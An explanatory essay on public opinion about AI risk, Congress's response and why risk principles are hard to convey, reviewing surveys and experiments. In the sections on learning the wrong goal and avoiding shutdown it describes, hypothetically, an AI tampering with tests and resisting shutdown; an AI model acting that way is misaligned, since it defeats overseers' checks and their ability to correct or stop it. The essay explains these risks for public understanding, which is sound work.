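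The events of 2026 are even harder to separate. The break-ins, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and the industry's calls for a slowdown came within two months of each other, during an election campaign in which data centres were a major issue. Most of the September warnings came from people inside AI companies, not from safety bodies. A safety institute could measure its own effect better by polling people before and after it publishes a report. It could randomly assign respondents to be interviewed just before or just after publication, then repeat the questions two months later. Other news could still affect the results, but much less than in polls taken a year apart.

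### Whether public attention leads Congress

Even a lasting change in public opinion affects legislation only if legislators respond to it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied whether public discussion of AI came before discussion of it in Congress. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He then used keywords to identify which discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

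Schiff first tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after allowing for the general growth in interest. He then tested whether adding the public's tweets to Congress's own earlier tweets and the newspaper's coverage improved predictions of what Congress would tweet over the following weeks.

In weeks when public discussion of AI was one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress posted about 1.5 extra tweets on the subject. Schiff calls this a 22% increase over a weekly baseline of 6.7, but his total of 1,477 congressional tweets in three years averages more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16%. A similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2% more public tweets. Because of this difference, Schiff thinks the public was leading and Congress was following.

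Heavy public discussion of innovation was associated with a 20% rise in congressional tweets about it, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For ethics the rise was 13%, which could be due to chance. But the difference between the two rises is also too small to distinguish from chance, so the study doesn't show that Congress ignored the public on ethics. Only 5% of the public tweets mentioned ethics, compared with 19% for innovation. People who use the hashtag #AI are also probably keener on the technology than most voters.

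The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5% to 8%. Something other than these public tweets must have caused most of the change in Congress. Schiff did not measure what academics and campaign groups did, but they are plausible causes. If they were responsible, experts may have influenced Congress directly, without first persuading the public.

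Public tweets about AI may also come before congressional ones without causing them. If a big AI story breaks on Monday, ordinary users may tweet about it that day and congressional offices on Thursday, even if no office read the public's tweets. Schiff acknowledges this possibility, which his method can't fully rule out. The study also ended three years before ChatGPT and measured tweets, not bills or votes. At best, it shows that public discussion can help put AI on the agenda.

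### Wide support and few laws

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The same gap between public opinion and law exists in Britain, where *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation. Polls suggest several reasons for the gap, and the most important is probably that few people base their vote on the issue.

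In surveys in five countries in 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. AI seemed more important by the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, a similar result to NBC's exit poll. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and about 90% named government corruption and a similar share named the cost of living. When CBS News (2026) asked them to choose their most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

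People who want regulation also disagree about who should do it. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 80% of registered voters preferred careful development to rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A member of Congress could therefore support careful development but leave oversight to the states or to companies, and a fair number of voters would agree.

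Some voter preferences are also hard to reconcile. In the September CBS News poll, most wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Either side in Congress can cite the result that suits it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. This is useful evidence of what people prefer when they have to choose, but it doesn't show whether anyone would vote against a legislator who chose differently.

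Parties may also see little to gain from taking up AI. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties look for issues that divide voters, whereas in their experiment the political statements made people more moderate. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement and still wanted to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced petition. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. A party could see this as an opportunity or decide that the issue wins no votes.

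The exit polls show that an opinion can have little effect on how people vote. Most Republican voters told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republicans. Opponents of data centres did back Democrats overall, and Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both won after making data centres a central part of their campaigns. Other candidates may copy them. However, the polls don't show how many votes the issue won, and an unpopular president and high prices would have helped Democrats anyway.

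## Why the principles behind AI risk are hard for the public to grasp

Voters can see a data centre and check an electricity bill, but it is harder for them to see why a computer program might escape its makers' control. That argument depends on risk principles, general ideas that explain why a technology may be dangerous. Four of these principles underlie most warnings about advanced AI. Surveys show that many people misunderstand how AI learns, which probably makes some of the principles harder to follow. But people can also understand a warning and still give it a low priority, sometimes for good reasons.

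### Learning the wrong goal

A system trained to meet a measurable target may pursue something its makers did not intend. Suppose managers at a call centre pay staff for keeping calls short, hoping they will solve problems quickly. Some will learn to hang up on difficult callers. AI developers face the same problem because they can reward only what they can measure. If they reward a program for writing code that passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests.

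AI developers choose the target and the training method, but nobody writes most of the resulting behaviour. People who misunderstand this usually assume that a computer does only what a programmer told it to do. If that were true of AI, a dangerous system would need a careless or malicious programmer, and someone could fix it by deleting the bad instruction.

The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

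| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How AI learns to write | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for it | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What a chatbot does when it answers | Guesses the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
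| | Passes on what a person in the background writes | 6% |

Using chatbots didn't seem to help people understand them, since only 27% of regular users knew how chatbots produce answers. People who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database or follows a list of rules have little reason to expect it to have unintended goals. They may therefore worry less about AI, but this is a guess because the reanalysis doesn't test it.

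Even a correct answer about how chatbots work can mislead people. Someone who has learned only that a chatbot guesses the next word might conclude that it could never pursue a goal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes the idea that chatbots are "just autocomplete." After the initial training on text, companies train their models further, often using people's ratings of the answers, and then connect them to tools that can act on what the model writes. Lin thinks researchers and policymakers also hold such simplified theories.

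Some people wrongly assume that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious or hate humans, as in films. This belief may be less common than campaigners fear. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only about one in ten Americans thought first of robots or science fiction when asked about AI, while chatbots were the most common answer.

### Avoiding shutdown

Many different goals give a system reason to keep power and avoid being shut down. One person may want to open a bakery and another to sail round the world, but both need money and both need to stay alive. Similarly, an AI system that manages a company's deliveries can't deliver anything after someone switches it off. If it is capable enough to understand this, it may have reason to prevent a shutdown even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It doesn't prove that every advanced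 system will resist shutdown, and developers may be able to train against the incentive.

The common reply to warnings about AI risk is that people can always turn the machine off, and many experts believe this too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 of the 1,090 emailed answered. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. Thirty-five percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own.

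Field also asked how well the experts knew some of the main concepts in AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates the gap. Experts in any field are unfamiliar with some specialised terms, and over 40% of these experts knew no more than the name of two standard ideas in statistical machine learning. But 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

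Experts who were familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned about AI. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The 15% figure is based on only about 25 people, who probably include most of the survey's safety researchers.

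Field's experiment with short readings is a better test of whether information changes minds. The survey randomly gave each expert one of four texts:

- an explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of why AI might pursue the wrong goals
- an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
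- a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction

The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but no change was statistically significant. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results don't suggest that a few minutes' reading converts sceptical experts, and the public starts with less background.

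### Growth by doubling

AI capability can grow exponentially, which means it multiplies by the same factor in each period. If pondweed doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30, it covers half the pond on day 29 and only about 3% on day 25. Someone who visits on day 25 could reasonably think there is no hurry.

Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After three years, it has doubled six times and reached 64. A forecaster who saw it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months might expect it to keep gaining 1 every six months, and would predict 1 + 6 = 7.

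| Time | Doubling every six months | Straight line from the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years | 16 | 5 |
| 3 years | 64 | 7 |

The two forecasts are identical at six months and still close after a year, so people have little early warning of the later gap. By the end, the straight-line forecast is about a ninth of the true figure.

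People often underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the pattern. Often about two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers, which suggests that a good chart may not correct the bias either.

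Steep growth so far also doesn't guarantee that a curve will continue. Several of Field's experts objected to their reading for this reason. One pointed out that if the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling in line with Moore's law, transistors would eventually have to be smaller than physics allows.

AI capability has no agreed unit. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. A safety body that warns legislators about doubling should therefore tell them what is doubling, why it expects the doubling to continue, and what systems could then do that they can't do now.

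### Small chances of very large losses

A small chance of a very large loss can matter more than a small loss that is likely. Most people accept this when they insure their homes, since few homes burn down but hardly anyone could afford to replace one.

Small yearly risks also build up. If the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 99%, and the chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance of a disaster within 30 years. This assumes that the risk stays the same and that one safe year doesn't make the next one safer. The usual misunderstanding is to treat 1% as practically zero and ignore how long the risk lasts.

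The size of the loss is also hard to grasp, because people's concern often barely rises with the number of victims. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

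### How bad people think extinction would be

Insensitivity to scale might lead people to treat human extinction as just another large disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the first step or the second was worse. Parfit thought the second step was worse, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but extinction would end its whole future.

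The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question and repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
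| People die, and any surviving humanity would have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless someone mentions it. A short reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. But the answers in the top row are correct by the standards of someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because more people die in the step from nobody to 80% than in the step from 80% to everyone.

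More recent research suggests that people already consider extinction fairly likely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The median Chinese participant said 15%. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should become society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

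Coleman and colleagues tried to change this in two experiments. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Considering the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not make people any more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other current issues. In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying a loss by its probability. Most of those who took it learned the method, but the lesson didn't change their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

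People's priorities also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but another group that ranked eight issues put extinction behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. On the same scale, the control group in one of the two experiments leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while the control group in the other leaned slightly towards current issues.

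These questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids, so people might answer differently about AI. But the answers suggest that understanding the numbers better won't be enough to make people treat AI risk as a priority. Someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still prefer to spend money on hospitals, perhaps because they put present suffering first or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

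### Whether information unites or divides people

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan has argued that many public disputes about risk arise because people tend to adopt the beliefs of their own social group, rather than because they lack information. In his view, knowledgeable people are better at finding reasons for those beliefs. If he is right, better explanations from safety bodies may not be enough to make people take a risk seriously.

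Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their science knowledge and numeracy. People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned, whereas they should have been more concerned if a lack of information explained low concern. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.2 on average, compared with 7.4 among those who favoured equality and collective action. Higher scores went with slightly less concern in the first group and slightly more in the second, so the best-informed people were the most divided. The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

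This is good evidence that scientific knowledge doesn't close such a gap, but weaker evidence that it widens the gap much. Within the two groups, the correlations between test scores and concern were −0.12 and 0.08, so test scores explained only about 1% of the variation in concern, and most of the gap would have existed even if knowledge had no effect.

Kahan's follow-up experiment has not held up well. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), he and his colleagues gave people a table of results from a study of either a skin cream or gun control. People who were good with numbers usually read the table more accurately, but this advantage disappeared when the correct answer went against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political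 issues. People were still biased, and were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But people who were good with numbers did better whether or not the answer suited their politics.

In *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*, Kahan and Peters had criticised an earlier failed replication for using too few people and reported a successful replication of their own. That criticism is harder to make of Stagnaro and colleagues, whose sample was twice the size of the original study's and who had checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Their result doesn't contradict the climate survey, which measured something different.

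The view that people lack information currently seems to fit AI better. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, and political ideology made no measurable difference. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) mentions an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

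However, these averages can hide a political division. Knowledge might increase support for regulation a lot on the left and hardly at all on the right, and researchers would see this only by comparing knowledgeable people from each side. People may also learn more about AI because they are interested in its dangers, in which case the knowledge isn't what made them want regulation.

Kahan's explanation also applies only to issues on which social groups already hold opposing positions, and American voters mostly don't yet hold them on AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating it. But Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties differ on regulation even though they are equally concerned. If party leaders keep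 taking opposite sides, as they began to in 2026, AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change did. Safety bodies would then gain less from clearer explanations and more from using messengers whom each side trusts, as Kahan and colleagues recommend.

### Problems the messengers create

Safety researchers make their ideas harder to follow by using terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight". Most of the machine learning experts in Field's survey barely knew these terms, so legislators are unlikely to understand them. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because the same ideas can be explained in ordinary words, as in the bakery and bus examples.

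Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but if this pattern is general, the public can't work out which expert to believe by learning more about today's AI.

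People may also suspect the motives of companies that warn about their own products. A company might be sincere, or it might want to make its technology sound powerful or win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government on regulating it.

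Some researchers share the suspicion. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of 100 prominent people in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the prominent people emphasised regulation. The researchers' own interpretation is that this emphasis was "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from wanting rules, though. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI.

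Warnings that go beyond the evidence can damage the credibility of later ones. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that this happened when campaigners used the threat of biological weapons to make AI risk vivid. Some policymakers came away thinking the threat was more urgent than it was, and safety advocates lost credibility when evidence then suggested that current models added little danger. Leicht says that policy organisations usually hedged their claims, but the hedges were lost in short meetings and press coverage.

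This is plausible, but Leicht offers no data on how many policymakers lost trust or whether the lost trust changed any decisions. The warning may also have been early rather than wrong. California's experts cited an OpenAI report on biological threats published four months after Leicht's article.

Even accurate warnings can look like false alarms. If an expert correctly says that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening this decade, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen, and if it doesn't, many people will conclude that the expert was wrong. Safety bodies can reduce this problem by stating what they expect to see and by when, but they can't avoid it completely.

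### Supporting precautions without understanding the mechanism

People don't need to understand a danger in detail to want protection from it. Few passengers could explain metal fatigue, but most want engineers to inspect aircraft. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. When asked to choose between pairs of invented proposals, people chose those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Many of these people presumably know no more about how a chatbot works than the Americans in the Searchlight survey. A third of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed signed its statement, although most had known little about AI.

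The reply is good when the question is whether to have any safety rules, but weaker when those rules have downsides. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that people want stronger oversight but are conflicted over how far regulation should go. People who don't understand what a rule would prevent may stop supporting it when an opponent says it will eliminate jobs or let China get ahead.

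The people who write rules also need to understand AI better than voters do, because they have to choose the right precautions. Lin found misconceptions about AI in the policies of academic publishers. Two publishers warn authors that a model may have incomplete knowledge because its training stopped at a certain date, but overlook that many chatbots can now search for newer information. Such mistakes could be more serious in a law. A legislator who thinks programmers write an AI's rules might make companies publish those rules, which would reveal little about what the system had learned. One who thinks people can always turn AI off might require an off switch but no test of whether the system would try to get around it.
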